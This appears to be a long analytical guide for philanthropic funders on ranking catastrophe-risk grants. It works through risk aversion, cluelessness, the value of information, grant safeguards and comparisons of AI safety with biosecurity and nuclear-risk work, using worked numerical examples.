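Duffy reports that aversion to the worst states raises the value of catastrophe prevention relative to other causes. The table supports this when the comparison is with the two models that count actual differences, under which most of the catastrophe projects were harmful, but not when it is with plain expected value. Moving from plain expected value to aversion to the worst states lowers Scenario 7 from about 44 times as good as malaria nets to about 6 times. Unlike the two-outcome example, Duffy's model also counts widespread animal suffering among the bad states, but Duffy doesn't say what causes the fall.

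Pettigrew (2022) points out in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* that extinction may not be the worst outcome. In his model, a very long and happy future has a 1 in 100,000 chance, and an equally long future that is as miserable as the other is happy has a 1 in 10 million chance. Preventing extinction raises both probabilities by the same proportion. Expected value favours prevention because the happy future is 100 times as likely.

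Squaring the weights changes that, because the happy future then counts as if its chance were 1 in 10 billion and the miserable one as if its chance were 1 in 5 million, which gives the miserable future 2,000 times the weight. Pettigrew concludes that a risk-averse person who accepts the usual case for protecting the long-run future might have to hasten extinction. He expects many readers to reject one of the assumptions instead, and doesn't say which conclusion is right.

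Counting the basis points by which spending reduces total risk treats permanent tyranny and extinction as equally bad. For a funder who thinks tyranny is worse, a technique that makes AI easier to control could lower the total risk and still make the worst outcome more likely. Anyone who gives extra weight to the worst outcomes should estimate the two risks separately.

### The case against difference-making risk aversion

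Greaves and colleagues argue that difference-making risk aversion is incompatible with pure benevolence, by which they mean simply wanting the world to be better. In their coin-toss example, one action adds 10 units for certain, while the other, which is stochastically dominant, adds nothing on heads and some amount on tails. A donor who applied squared probability weights to the difference made would choose the certain 10 units unless the other action added more than 40 units on tails.

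The other argument concerns donors acting together. Rio and Renzo each choose between a safe project and a risky one. The safe project saves two lives for certain but does harm equivalent to, say, 0.1 lives. The risky one saves either four lives or none, with equal chances, and whenever one donor's risky project fails, the other's succeeds. Each donor dislikes the 50% chance of achieving nothing and picks the safe project. Together they do 3.8 lives' worth of good, but they would have saved four lives for certain if both had chosen the risky project.

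Rio and Renzo have no false beliefs to correct, unlike two friends who miss each other at lunch because each guessed wrongly where the other would go. Telling each other their plans wouldn't help, since each prefers the safe project whatever the other does. Greaves and colleagues prove that donors who share the same probabilities and maximise the same expected value always have a stable set of choices that avoids this kind of loss. They conclude that Rio and Renzo's attitude causes the loss.

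AI safety funders could run into a similar problem. Suppose ten funders with k = 2 each choose between a project like A and a project like B, and all the results are independent. Each funder picks B, which they value at 0.9 bp, compared with 0.8 bp for A. The ten B projects together remove an expected 9.25 bp. Ten A projects would remove an expected 11 bp, with about a 4% chance of raising risk overall, compared with 15% for a single A project. If the funders applied k = 2 to their combined effect instead, they would choose the ten A projects, which they would value at about 10.9 bp.

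Unlike Rio and Renzo, these funders do worse only on average. Their caution would look wiser if all ten As rested on the same mistaken theory.

Rio and Renzo would also avoid the problem if they judged their combined effect, but Greaves and colleagues ask why the group should include only those two and not everyone. They don't claim that difference-making risk aversion is always wrong, because morality may include more than benevolence, and they admit that the argument from collective action isn't conclusive.

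### Replies and repairs

One practical defence of difference-making risk aversion is that funders know much more about what their own grants might change than about how good the world will be overall. Avoiding harm where they can see it may therefore be a sensible working rule, much as children are usually better off if parents look after their own. A defender can add that the coin-toss example is unusual, because in it the better action helps exactly when the world would otherwise have gone badly.

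That reply is only partly convincing. Tarsney showed that wide enough uncertainty about the rest of the world can make the option with the higher expected value dominant even when its success is unrelated to how everything else goes. The rule might still help funders who overestimate their own projects, but they could also correct their estimates directly.

Another defence is that what a person actually causes matters morally. Most people blame a drunk driver who kills a child more than an equally drunk one who gets home safely, although both took the same risk. On this view, a funder should regard a catastrophe it helped to cause as worse than one it failed to prevent. The people who would suffer from a backfire also never agreed to the gamble. Both reasons for setting k above 1 concern responsibility, and a funder who relies on them should admit to accepting a somewhat more dangerous world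 in exchange.

Greaves and colleagues suspect that the real motive is often a wish for one's own life to have meaning. They think this motive is hard to defend in people who hope to find that meaning in benevolence. But concern about wasted effort doesn't have to be self-centred. Suppose a philanthropist moves millions from feeding children to improving the lives of farmed insects, believing there is only a 1% chance that insects feel anything. An onlooker can object that the money will almost certainly achieve nothing, without caring whether the philanthropist's life has meaning.

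*Better difference-making views* tries to keep the concern while removing the bias towards doing nothing. One of its proposals is to score a project against the default, score the default against the project, and subtract the second score from the first. With a simple harm weight k, this removes the aversion completely. A scores 1.4 − 0.3k against no project, and no project scores 0.3 − 1.4k against A, so the difference is 1.1 × (1 + k). B's difference is 0.925 × (1 + k), so A stays ahead of B at every k.

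A more promising proposal gives less than proportional weight to large effects in either direction. If the value of an effect is the square root of its size, with a minus sign for harm, C scores 0.73, B 0.65 and A 0.49. Harm counts no more than an equal benefit under this rule, but B still beats A because A depends on a larger, less likely success. A funder who is wary of long shots but doesn't think harm deserves extra weight could use this rule.

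Rethink Priorities finds no decisive argument for any one theory of risk. It still calculates expected value, but also plans to use rules that give extra weight to bad outcomes, and to look for options that do well under all of these methods. Its Cross-Cause Fund also uses several risk profiles. Among the three projects, C ranks first under expected value, any harm weight from 1 to 16, squared weights applied to basis points, and aversion to catastrophe. B beats it only at extreme harm weights, or if the funder counts only catastrophes actually prevented or caused. A funder who can get the team to restrict release therefore doesn't need to settle most of this debate, but one who can choose only between A and B has to decide how much worse causing harm is than failing to prevent it.

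## What to do when the evidence does not settle the sign

The rankings of A, B and C are all based on a 70% chance, q, that an effect of A would be good. Suppose the funder asks ten well-informed people to estimate q and gets answers from 20% to 80%, all with sensible reasons. The funder could average the answers, but another sensible way of weighing them might give a figure below A's break-even point of one third.

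People disagree about whether a best guess is enough when the evidence does not settle the sign. Some argue that it is, because the money has to go somewhere and even keeping it is a kind of bet. Others reply that a guess gives no reason to fund A if an equally defensible guess would have counted against A. A funder in that position faces cluelessness, meaning it has no non-arbitrary basis for judging whether an action's overall effect is good or bad.

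### Simple and complex cluelessness

Every action has effects that nobody can foresee. Helping an old lady across the road delays her, her helper and many other people by a few seconds, which changes who meets whom and which children they conceive. Greaves argues in *Cluelessness* that these effects don't cancel out in reality. A sum of random steps tends to move further from zero as the number of steps grows, so the unforeseen effects are probably larger than the benefit of the help.

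The unforeseeable long-run effects of helping an old lady cancel out in expected value. For any story in which helping her leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible story in which not helping her does. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and considers it harmless.

Complex cluelessness arises when there are reasons to think one option's indirect effects would be much better than another's, different reasons to think they would be much worse, and no clear way to weigh those reasons against each other. Greaves's example is malaria nets, which charity evaluators rate highly for preventing the deaths of young children. Preventing those deaths also changes the size of the population, and that effect could outweigh the direct benefit. There are serious arguments on both sides about whether a larger population would be good or bad.

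Project A fits this description. Open publication lets other safety researchers check and extend the work, but it also lets companies build stronger systems sooner. These two effects aren't symmetric, so symmetry can't justify treating them as equally likely. Greaves points out that no plausible principle requires even odds whenever the arguments are inconclusive. A funder who set q at 50% just because the arguments were inconclusive would get an expected effect of +0.5 bp and fund A based on a probability that no evidence supports.

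### Using a set of estimates

The funder could instead keep every value of q from 0.2 to 0.8. With A's other inputs unchanged, the expected effect is

0.5 × 4 × [q − (1 − q) × 0.5] = 3q − 1.

| q | A's expected effect | A compared with B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.4 bp | −1.325 bp |
| 0.33 | 0 | −0.925 bp |
| 0.64 | 0.925 bp | 0 |
| 0.8 | 1.4 bp | +0.475 bp |

The estimates range from −0.4 to 1.4 bp, so they differ in sign. They also differ on whether A is better than B.

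Greaves considers three rules for choosing with a set of estimates. They give different answers for a funder who can pay for A, pay for B or do nothing, and who treats B's 0.925 bp as settled:

- The liberal rule accepts an option unless another option is better on every estimate. It accepts both A and B, but it rejects doing nothing, because B is always better than that.
- The restrictive rule accepts an option only if no other is better on any estimate. It rejects all three, since A is worse than B when q is low and B is worse than A when q is high.
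- The supervaluational rule gives no definite verdict on an option that is best on some estimates but not on others. It rejects doing nothing and leaves the status of both A and B unsettled.

Greaves finds the supervaluational rule the most promising explanation of why such choices feel uncomfortable. Under the liberal rule, choosing between A and B would be like choosing between two identical bales of hay, which shouldn't trouble anyone. But she doubts that the problem is very deep. Choosing a degree, having children and giving up caffeine all involve conflicting reasons with no agreed weights, and most people decide without much anguish.

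Lewis (2023), in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, proposes keeping a single probability and also considering how fragile it is, meaning how much it would be likely to change with further thought. Two funders might both put q at 70%, the first after a year of study and the second after five minutes. They would make the same choice today, but the second has much more to gain from another week of work.

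### Possibilities nobody has thought of

The range from 0.2 to 0.8 covers only considerations that the ten advisers know about. Anthony DiGiovanni, who has written a series of essays on the subject for the EA Forum (the effective altruists' forum), thinks the real range is much wider. The argument, as set out by DiGiovanni (2026), in a summary also titled *Cluelessness*, has three premises:

1. To prefer one action to another for the good of everyone it affects, a person must in some sense expect that an ideal version of themselves, able to weigh every consequence, would give it the higher expected value.
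2. If the person's grasp of the consequences is vague enough, they have no basis for expecting that verdict or the opposite one.
3. Everyone's grasp of the total consequences, across the cosmos, is in fact that vague.

It follows that nobody has an impartial reason to prefer any action to any other.

*Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (DiGiovanni, 2025) defends the third premise, which is the most surprising, with an example about campaigning for the welfare of digital minds. A supporter might discover that public sympathy for AI systems would make it easier for a hostile one to take over. That discovery should affect the supporter's view of what else they have missed, but it's unclear how. People also discover considerations in a biased way. Those who like to act tend to notice reasons for acting, and everyone hears most about whatever interests their friends.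 People can't correct for the overall bias because they don't know its direction.

DiGiovanni then works through a case from AI safety, research on AI control (ways of restraining AI systems that might have harmful aims). In one version, the research makes a future run by rogue AI 2 percentage points less likely. It makes a future run by benevolent humans 1 point more likely, a future run by malevolent humans 0.1 points more likely, and all other futures 0.9 points more likely. If these four futures are worth 0.7, 2, −0.2 and 0 units, the effect of the research is

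−0.02 × 0.7 + 0.01 × 2 − 0.001 × 0.2 = +0.0058.

If the benevolent human future is worth only 0.2 units, the total falls to −0.0122. In another version, the values stay fixed, but the research raises rather than lowers the chance of the rogue-AI future by half a point, perhaps because it makes companies complacent. The total again turns negative. DiGiovanni says he made these numbers up because he thinks nobody has grounds for more precise ones.

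A funder who measures spending by how many basis points it takes off the probability of catastrophe avoids the first reversal, which depends on how good a human future would be compared with one run by AI. The second still applies, because research that makes companies complacent may raise that probability.

### Replies

Greaves and MacAskill (2021) argue in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* that effects on the far future matter most in judging how good our options are. They don't think any reasonable set of estimates would include one as low as 0.001 lives saved per $100 spent on reducing AI risk. At that rate, a $100 million project would save 1,000 lives, equivalent to reducing extinction risk by about 0.001 basis points if only people alive today count. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper, they examine five versions of the cluelessness objection and conclude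 that none defeats their argument.

DiGiovanni thinks they greatly understate the potential for backfire. Their claim is also about AI risk work in general, so it could hold for the best work in the field but not for A. If the adviser who put A's q at 20% has sensible reasons, a reasonable set of estimates for A does include a negative one.

Some defenders of work on extinction risk reply that they never needed to evaluate the whole future. They claim only that a project can lower the chance of extinction, which they consider a tractable factual question, and that survival is worth protecting because survivors can correct their mistakes. The first claim is close to what a funder estimates when counting basis points of risk reduction, and it avoids the question of what happens in distant galaxies. But the funder still has to find out whether open publication speeds up AI and whether a safety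 test creates false confidence, since both affect the chance of extinction. The point about correcting mistakes is also weaker if people survive under a permanent tyranny.

Others reply that unknown effects should cancel out, since nobody knows which way they point. DiGiovanni answers that each new discovery is evidence about what remains undiscovered, which breaks the symmetry. When Robi Rahman, a commenter on his summary, suggested updating in the direction of the discovery, DiGiovanni replied that the evidence points in several directions at once.

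Another objection, which DiGiovanni attributes to Richard Ngo, is that the argument proves too much, since people also face unknown possibilities in ordinary decisions. DiGiovanni replies that the difference is one of degree. An ordinary choice usually comes out the same however one fills in the missing details, but a choice about the whole future doesn't. A funder looking at the next 20 years falls somewhere between these two cases.

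Forecasters' track records give some support to relying on best guesses. Lewis argues that people who predict hard geopolitical questions better than chance can expect similar thinking to help with choices like these. DiGiovanni objects that nobody has checked such judgements against total consequences. That objection is weaker for events a funder can check within a few years, such as whether AI companies adopt A's method.

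### The 2026 competition

The EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026), held in August, invited critiques of DiGiovanni's argument. Aldred (2026), in *Results: Cluelessness Critiques Competition*, reports that it attracted 76 essays. The three judges, including DiGiovanni, awarded the ordinary prizes but withheld an extra one of up to $50,000 because no essay had significantly changed their minds.

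*Challenging the unawareness argument with third actions and mixed actions* (Thornley, 2026) describes a person who is completely clueless about whether some claim is true. They can bet that it is true, bet that it is false, or save one person for certain. Either bet saves 100 people if it wins and no one if it loses. Neither bet is better than the certain option on every estimate of the claim's probability, because on some estimates the bet is almost sure to lose. But if they toss a fair coin to choose between the bets, they save 50 people on average, whatever the chance that the claim is true. So they have good reason to reject the certain option.

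Thornley concludes from this that we should choose an option that is strictly best on at least one reasonable estimate. In practice, that means picking a reasonable set of probabilities and maximising expected value. One judge objected that such an option may look terrible on other reasonable estimates. For instance, staying at a relatively responsible AI company might be best on one view, while leaving to campaign for a pause might be best on another. Thornley had also proposed a quick test for ruling out an action, based on whether slightly larger and slightly smaller versions of it would do at least as well, but withdrew the test after a commenter found a flaw.

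Magnus Vinding, who shared second place, suggested measuring how strongly a set of estimates favours one option. One of his formulas divides the difference between the midpoints of two ranges by the sum of their half-widths. A's range has a midpoint of 0.5 bp and a half-width of 0.9, so A scores 0.5 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.56, against doing nothing. Against B, it scores −0.425 ÷ 0.9, or about −0.47. The ranges stop overlapping at a score of 1, so B has a moderate advantage over A. One judge doubted that anyone knows where their range ends, and the score is sensitive to those endpoints. If q could be as low as 10%, A's score against doing nothing would fall to about 0.33.

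West (2026) argues in *Unawareness as a computational constraint* that people often already have the relevant facts but haven't worked out what they imply. If so, more thinking could reduce the problem even without new evidence.

### What each side recommends

| Position | General advice | Advice on A and B, if q is between 0.2 and 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Lewis | Act on a best guess, and study the fragile ones | Fund A if the best guess for q is above 64%, otherwise B |
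| Greaves and MacAskill | Keep funding work on AI risk | No direct advice on A, since their claim is about AI risk work in general |
| Thornley | Choose something that is best on at least one reasonable estimate | Fund A or B, but don't do nothing |
| Vinding | Compare by degrees, and fund research and flexible resources | Lean towards B |
| DiGiovanni | Decide on grounds other than total consequences | No impartial reason to choose either |

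DiGiovanni doesn't conclude that nothing matters. He thinks people can still follow other values, such as honesty and compassion. Anyone who prefers to set aside the effects they can't weigh should, he suggests, arguably favour causes with near-term benefits. (Rethink Priorities' Cross-Cause Fund handles cluelessness with a separate factor in its model.)

B lowers risk on every estimate compared with doing nothing, but DiGiovanni explains that this alone doesn't give a cautious funder reason to choose B over A, because B isn't better than A on every estimate. Funding B can even raise risk if it displaces something else. Suppose that it causes another funder to abandon A. If q is 80%, the grant lowers risk by 0.925 bp through B but loses the 1.4 bp reduction from A, so overall it raises risk by almost 0.5 bp.

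### What it is worth to find out

Suppose that the funder goes back to a best guess of 70% for q and can learn, before choosing between A and B, whether an effect of A would be good or bad. The value of information is the expected improvement in the decision:

- There is a 70% chance of learning that an effect would be good. The funder then chooses A, which is worth 0.5 × 4 = 2 bp.
- There is a 30% chance of learning that it would be bad. A would be worth 0.5 × −2 = −1 bp, so the funder chooses B, worth 0.925 bp.
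- The average with the information is 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 0.925 = 1.6775 bp.
- Without the information, the funder chooses A, worth 1.1 bp.

The difference is about 0.58 basis points. About half of it comes from avoiding A's harm and the rest from having B to switch to. At $100 million per basis point, the funder should be willing to pay up to about $58 million to find out.

This assumes that B's estimate stays at 0.925 bp whatever the funder learns about A, which is reasonable for biosecurity work with separate methods and staff. The assumption would be poor for C, which is the same research as A, because evidence that lowered A's estimate would probably lower C's too.

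No real study could reveal the sign with certainty. A review that gave the right answer 80% of the time, whether the effect was good or bad, would be worth about 0.31 bp. Below about 57% accuracy, it would be worth nothing, because even an unfavourable result would leave A ahead of B. The funder would also do better to pay for A now if waiting for certain knowledge reduced the value of both projects by more than about a third.

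A funder who does not want to settle on one value of q can use the same calculation. For any q from 0.2 to 0.8, knowing the sign for certain is worth between 0.2 bp and about 0.7 bp. So people who disagree about whether to fund A could still agree to pay for a cheap, accurate study.

DiGiovanni doubts that even learning is safe to recommend, because it can lead someone to a worse project than they would otherwise have chosen. Kirdan (2026), in *Why complete cluelessness is counterintuitive to me*, finds it strange to be clueless about whether to learn, but admits that new information can sometimes widen a range of estimates and that gathering it takes time and money. These worries are stronger objections to years of open-ended reflection than to a short study of whether leading AI companies would use A's method.

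### Safeguards in the grant

A funder who decides to go ahead can still limit some kinds of harm through the terms of the grant.

Suppose a funder stages its payments, and the first $20 million pays for a fifth of A and produces a fifth of its effects. A review with 80% accuracy then determines whether the other $80 million goes to A or, at the same rate of return, to B. This plan is worth about 1.35 bp, compared with 1.1 bp for committing the whole sum to A at the start. But if the first paper does all the harm, stopping afterwards prevents none of it, and the plan is worth about 1.16 bp. Staging works best against harm that grows with spending, as when a training course sends more graduates into capabilities work each year.

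**Publication conditions.** Restricting release turns A into C, which does much less expected harm for almost the same expected benefit. The restriction has to be in place before the work starts, since nobody can recall a published method. It limits capabilities externalities but may make false reassurance worse by keeping out critics who would have found the errors. It also gives more power to whoever has access, which matters if the results could help a small group seize control. Researchers' careers depend on publishing, so someone else should decide what to release.

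Outside reviewers can catch a harm that the applicants have overlooked, especially if the funder includes among them a critic and someone who knows what AI companies can sell. If DiGiovanni is right about biased discovery, five reviewers from the same social circle may catch little more than one would. Reviewers can't flag a danger that nobody has imagined, and showing them sensitive results creates another way for those results to leak.

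A funder can agree with the team in advance on a stopping rule that sets out what would end the grant. For example, payments might stop if a leading company used the method to speed up training but not to make its models safer. A written rule makes it harder for a funder to explain away bad news about a project it likes. It can limit continuing harm that leaves visible signs, but it can't undo a change in the law or restore trust between rival countries. It also gives the team a reason to hide signs of harm.

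**Diversification.** Suppose A is worth 1.4 bp if open research mainly helps safety teams and −0.4 bp if it mainly helps companies race. A campaign to limit AI development might be worth −0.4 bp in the first case and 1.4 bp in the second. Either one alone could be worse than doing nothing, but together they are worth 1 bp in both cases. Thornley credits Michael St. Jules with the general point that a portfolio can do good on every view even if no single project in it does.

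The example works only because the projects fail in opposite circumstances, unlike grants that rest on the same theory of AI risk. A portfolio can also have a positive total effect even if one of its projects does harm. Together, A and B remove between about 0.5 and 2.3 bp over the same range of q, but A's contribution relative to funding B alone ranges from −0.4 to 1.4 bp. Spreading money across projects does not protect against a single mistake large enough to cause a catastrophe.

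### When the most optimistic funder decides

Each of these safeguards relies on one funder's judgement. If several funders judge a project separately and any one of them can fund it alone, the project goes ahead when the most optimistic one approves. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse.

Suppose a project would add 0.5 bp of risk. Ten careful, unbiased funders estimate its effect independently, and each makes a random error with a standard deviation of 1 bp. Each funder has about a 31% chance of thinking that the project lowers risk, and the chance that at least one of them thinks so is about 97%. On average, the most optimistic funder will believe that the project removes about 1 bp.

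An applicant's earlier rejections are therefore evidence that the project may be harmful. A project that nobody has funded may look neglected even though nine funders have considered it and thought it harmful. A funder should ask why the others declined before treating the lack of money as an opportunity. Some will have had unrelated reasons, such as a full budget.

Funders could also agree to go ahead only if most of them approve. If at least six of the ten had to approve, the harmful project would have only about a 5% chance of going ahead. But the rule would also have about a 17% chance of blocking a project that removes 0.5 bp. It makes most sense for irreversible steps, such as publishing a dangerous method, and it helps less if the funders rely on the same mistaken source.

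The curse applies to researchers as well. If ten teams have the same result and nine keep it private, the tenth can still publish it. C's restrictions protect against that only if the other teams either lack the result or follow similar rules.

### Forecasting what a grant will change

In August 2026, FutureSearch, a company that sells an AI forecasting tool, used it on 18 AI safety funding proposals. An employee of the company published the results. For each proposal, the tool forecast the chance of a specified outcome by the end of 2028 if the donor gave nothing, part of the request or all of it. The forecast for no donation allowed for other donors stepping in, so the comparison addresses what this donor's money would change. These are some of the results:

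| Organisation | Outcome | Full request | Chance with no donation | Chance with full donation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 250 parliamentarians from G7 countries other than the US back its campaign statements | $1 million | 39% | 70% |
| Transluce | Two leading AI companies or safety institutes document use of its tools in official evaluations | $1.96 million | 21% | 31% |
| AI Safety Camp | Recognised safety groups adopt two of its outputs | $50,000 | 16% | 26% |
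| PauseAI US | Ten members of Congress sign its public letter | $450,000 | 7% | 15% |
| Timaeus | Two outside safety groups use or extend its methods | $589,000 | 46% | 49% |

Full funding raised the chance of a proposal's outcome by an average of 14 percentage points across all 18 proposals. The author warns against ranking the proposals by this increase, because their outcomes differ in importance and their requests in size.

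The outcomes all measure uptake, meaning that someone outside the project uses, cites or endorses it, so none of them could show that a project did harm. RLHF would have scored very well on such a measure, whether or not Habryka is right that it sped up AI. A testing tool that gave companies false confidence could also score well, as could a campaign that won 250 supporters but turned a larger number of politicians against AI safety. Open publication makes uptake easier, so A would probably score higher than C, although C removes more risk.

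The author acknowledges that the tool gives too little weight to warning signs that barely affect the chance of uptake. It also relied on public web pages, without any contact with the applicants.

A donor could use the same method to look for harm by adding a second question to each proposal. For a project like A, the donor could ask whether a leading AI company will report using the results to train more capable models by the end of 2028, and for a campaign, whether support for AI safety laws will have split further along party lines. If the forecasts indicate that a donation would raise the chance of the bad outcome as well as the good one, the donor can revise both q and the size of the possible harm before paying.

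## Ranking AI safety against biosecurity and nuclear-risk work

A funder can compare A's 1.1 bp with B's 0.925 bp because both figures measure the change in the probability of an existential catastrophe, from any cause, over the same period. Real estimates are seldom this comparable. One grantmaker may report the chance that AI takes over by 2035, another the expected deaths from pandemics over a century, and a third the chance that any country uses a nuclear weapon.

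### Conditions for a fair ranking

To put such estimates on the same footing, a funder needs:

- one outcome measure
- one time horizon
- one set of baseline risks
- the same kind of comparator for every project
- the effect of the next grant, not an average over past ones
- an equally hard search for harm in every field

The ranking of nuclear work depends heavily on which outcome is measured. If a project cuts the chance of nuclear war by 10 bp, and one nuclear war in 50 would lead to an existential catastrophe, the project removes 0.2 bp of existential risk. Comparing the 10 bp with A's 1.1 bp would wrongly rank the nuclear project first, since A's figure is for existential risk, and on that measure the nuclear project comes well behind. A funder who cares mainly about people alive today could reasonably rank projects by expected deaths instead, but would have to re-estimate the AI and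 biosecurity projects in deaths too.

The choice of time horizon can also reverse the ranking. If a biosecurity project removes 0.05 bp of risk a year for 40 years and an AI project removes 1 bp within ten years, the AI project has removed more risk after ten years (1 bp against 0.5) but less after 40 (1 bp against 2).

Inconsistent comparators cause a less visible problem. If evaluators subtract what other funders would have paid for anyway from a biosecurity project's impact but not from an AI safety project's, the biosecurity project looks worse only because it was evaluated more carefully.

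Averages over each field's past work mislead most when money has recently moved between fields. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, a forum post about grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, reports that 86% of that year's money went to AI and 7% to biosecurity. Its author has the impression that the fund used to spread its money more widely and give more to nuclear risk. If other funders have made the same shift, good nuclear projects may be short of money while the best AI projects already have it, and the averages would not reflect this.

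### Baseline risks that don't add up

Separate teams can each produce a sensible model and still contradict one another. Suppose three teams agree that the total existential risk over some period is 20%. The AI team attributes 90% of it to AI, the biosecurity team attributes 30% to pandemics, and the nuclear team attributes 15% to nuclear war. Those shares add up to 135%, and the three risks (18%, 6% and 3%) add up to 27%, more than the agreed 20%.

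An AI project that cuts AI risk by 0.1% of its size then removes 1.8 bp, and a biosecurity project that cuts pandemic risk by 0.4% of its size removes 2.4 bp. A funder who copies both figures into one table will choose biosecurity. But if the AI team is right that AI accounts for 90% of the total risk, pandemics can account for at most 10%. If they account for 7%, the biosecurity project removes only 0.56 bp, and the AI project removes more. If the other two teams are right, AI accounts for 55% of the total, and the AI project removes 1.1 bp, less than half of the biosecurity project's 2.4 bp.

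Some catastrophes also fall under two fields. If the AI team's 10% includes a 1% chance of a pandemic designed with AI, and the biosecurity team's 2% includes the same 1%, the total is 11%, not 12%. Either field might prevent such a pandemic, but only one can be credited with doing so.

### How one risk changes the value of reducing another

People who survive a pandemic may still die in an AI catastrophe. Suppose the two risks are independent, at 1% for pandemics and 10% for AI. The chance of surviving both is 0.99 × 0.90, or 89.1%. Taking 10 bp off the pandemic risk raises it by 9 bp, because one time in ten the people it saves would be lost to AI anyway. In general,

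gain in survival = cut in one risk × (1 − the other risk).

If the AI risk is 50%, the same biosecurity project raises survival by only 5 bp. Taking 10 bp off the AI risk raises survival by 9.9 bp in both cases, since the pandemic risk is only 1%. So the more dangerous AI is, the less a biosecurity project achieves relative to an AI project with the same headline figure. (B's figures don't need this correction, because they already count catastrophes from any cause.)

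AI can also raise the value of biosecurity work. A commenter on the forum post *Do short AI timelines make other cause areas useless* thinks that lack of knowledge is the main obstacle to making biological weapons, and that projects to prevent them would look much better if AI removed that obstacle. Suppose this raised pandemic risk from 1% to 3%. A project that cuts pandemic risk by one hundredth would then remove 3 basis points of risk instead of 1. Even with AI risk at 50%, the project would raise survival by 1.5 basis points, compared with 0.9 in the original case.

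A funder who believes AI is extremely dangerous can't conclude from that alone that biosecurity matters less. Its relative importance depends on whether the danger comes mainly from AI systems acting on their own or from people using them to make weapons.

### Harm from biosecurity work

Research on dangerous germs sometimes produces knowledge that others consider dangerous. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, made versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets. They wanted to learn which mutations to watch for in nature. A US government advisory board first asked the journals to leave out details that would help others repeat the work. It changed its position after the teams revised their papers, and both were published in 2012.

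Six years later, a Canadian team described how it had rebuilt horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from DNA ordered by mail. The team hoped to develop a better smallpox vaccine. Critics objected that the paper would help anyone who wanted to recreate smallpox itself, which no longer exists outside two official laboratories.

Nobody has traced an outbreak to either publication, so they show how harm could happen but not how often it does. The anthrax letters of 2001 are stronger evidence, since they killed five people in the United States. The Justice Department concluded in 2010 that the sender was Bruce Ivins, who worked on anthrax vaccines at the US Army's main biodefence laboratory. Ivins had died before any trial, and a National Academies panel later found that the scientific evidence alone couldn't prove where the spores came from. If the department was right, a programme meant to protect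 people from anthrax supplied both the spores and the expertise.

In B's figures, only 5% of its effects are bad. That might be reasonable for a project that stockpiles masks or improves ventilation, since an attacker could learn very little from it. It would be optimistic for a project that alters viruses. If 20% of B's effects were bad and the bad outcome were 6 bp instead of 1, B would remove 0.5 × (0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 6), or 0.2 bp. An evaluator should therefore ask biosecurity teams, as well as AI teams, who else could use their results and for what.

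### Harm from nuclear-risk work

Disarmament reduces the number of weapons that could go off, but it may also remove a reason not to attack. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to give up the nuclear warheads it had inherited from the Soviet Union, and Russia, Britain and the United States promised to respect its borders. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. The political scientist John Mearsheimer had argued in 1993 that Ukraine should keep nuclear weapons to deter Russia. Others reply that Moscow controlled the launch codes, and that a struggle over the warheads could itself have started a war. Both arguments depend on what would have happened if Ukraine had tried to keep the weapons, so the invasion doesn't settle which is right.

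Defences can provoke a response from rivals. In 2002 the United States left the treaty limiting missile defences, saying it needed protection against attacks from smaller states. In March 2018 Vladimir Putin presented several new nuclear weapons, including an underwater drone and a nuclear-powered cruise missile, as Russia's answer. Russia may have wanted such weapons anyway, and blaming the United States suited Putin. Still, the case shows why a forecast of a defence's effect has to include the rival's response.

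A policy can make nuclear war less likely and still raise existential risk. Suppose that taking missiles off high alert cuts the yearly chance of an accidental nuclear war from 5 basis points to 3, but also makes a rival slightly readier to strike first in a crisis, which raises the yearly chance of a deliberate war from 2 basis points to 3. The total chance of nuclear war falls by 1 basis point a year. But if a deliberate war is three times as likely as an accidental one to end in existential catastrophe, the added risk from deliberate war is greater than the risk removed from accidental war.

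Most philanthropic nuclear grants pay for research, meetings and advocacy, which seldom decide what a government does. A single grant is therefore much less likely to help or harm than these examples suggest. This lowers the chance of any effect (p) but does not settle whether the effect would be good or bad. The same is true of a campaign to regulate AI.

### An earlier comparison: resilient foods

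In 2022 David Denkenberger, Anders Sandberg, Ross Tieman and Joshua Pearce published a comparison of AI safety with work on resilient foods, such as mushrooms, which people could still produce if smoke from a nuclear war or ash from a volcano blocked the sun. Denkenberger runs a nonprofit that works on such foods.

The comparison used Monte Carlo simulation to estimate how much each kind of spending would protect humanity's long-run future. One version took some inputs from a survey of researchers on catastrophic risk, and the other used one author's judgement. In both, resilient foods were about 99% likely to be a better use of the next dollar than AI safety, and still more than 80% likely after resilient foods had received about $100 million. The median estimate for AI safety implies a cost of roughly $250 million per basis point once that field had spent about $3 billion.

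These headline results do not show any allowance for harm from AI safety work. The median cost could be the same whether the worst cases achieved nothing or raised the risk. The probability that one option beats the other doesn't measure harm either, because an AI safety project can do good and still lose to resilient foods. A larger chance of harm from AI safety would only have strengthened the result, so this gap is no reason to doubt the ranking.

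Resilient foods could also do harm, because leaders who expect their people to have food after a nuclear war might fear such a war less. If the foods cut the chance that a nuclear war becomes an existential catastrophe by a quarter, they would have to make nuclear war a third more likely to cancel the benefit, which seems a large effect for a food programme to have. A funder should still scrutinise this possibility as closely as the claim that safety research speeds up AI.

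AI has become far more capable since 2022, and more money is available for AI safety, so the comparison's percentages are now a poor guide to the next grant in either field.

### The Cross-Cause Fund

Rethink Priorities launched its Cross-Cause Fund in May 2026. The fund divides donations among eight other funds, three of which work on catastrophic risks. Sentinel Bio works on biosecurity, and Longview Philanthropy runs the other two, the Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund and the Frontier AI Fund. The remaining five work on global health or animal welfare. Rethink Priorities discloses that it has received grants from Longview, and says it estimates each fund's cost-effectiveness independently.

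Staff simulate the effects of the next dollar to each fund thousands to millions of times, and record them by period, from the next few years to more than 500 years ahead. For the catastrophe funds, they count years of human life. They largely assume a "time of perils", in which existential risk is unusually high now but falls if humanity gets through. Under that assumption, preventing a catastrophe is worth an enormous number of future lives. Duffy, who worked on the model, accepts that risk might instead stay flat, or rise and fall repeatedly. If it stayed high, another catastrophe would probably soon end the future that a grant had saved, so all three funds would be worth much less.

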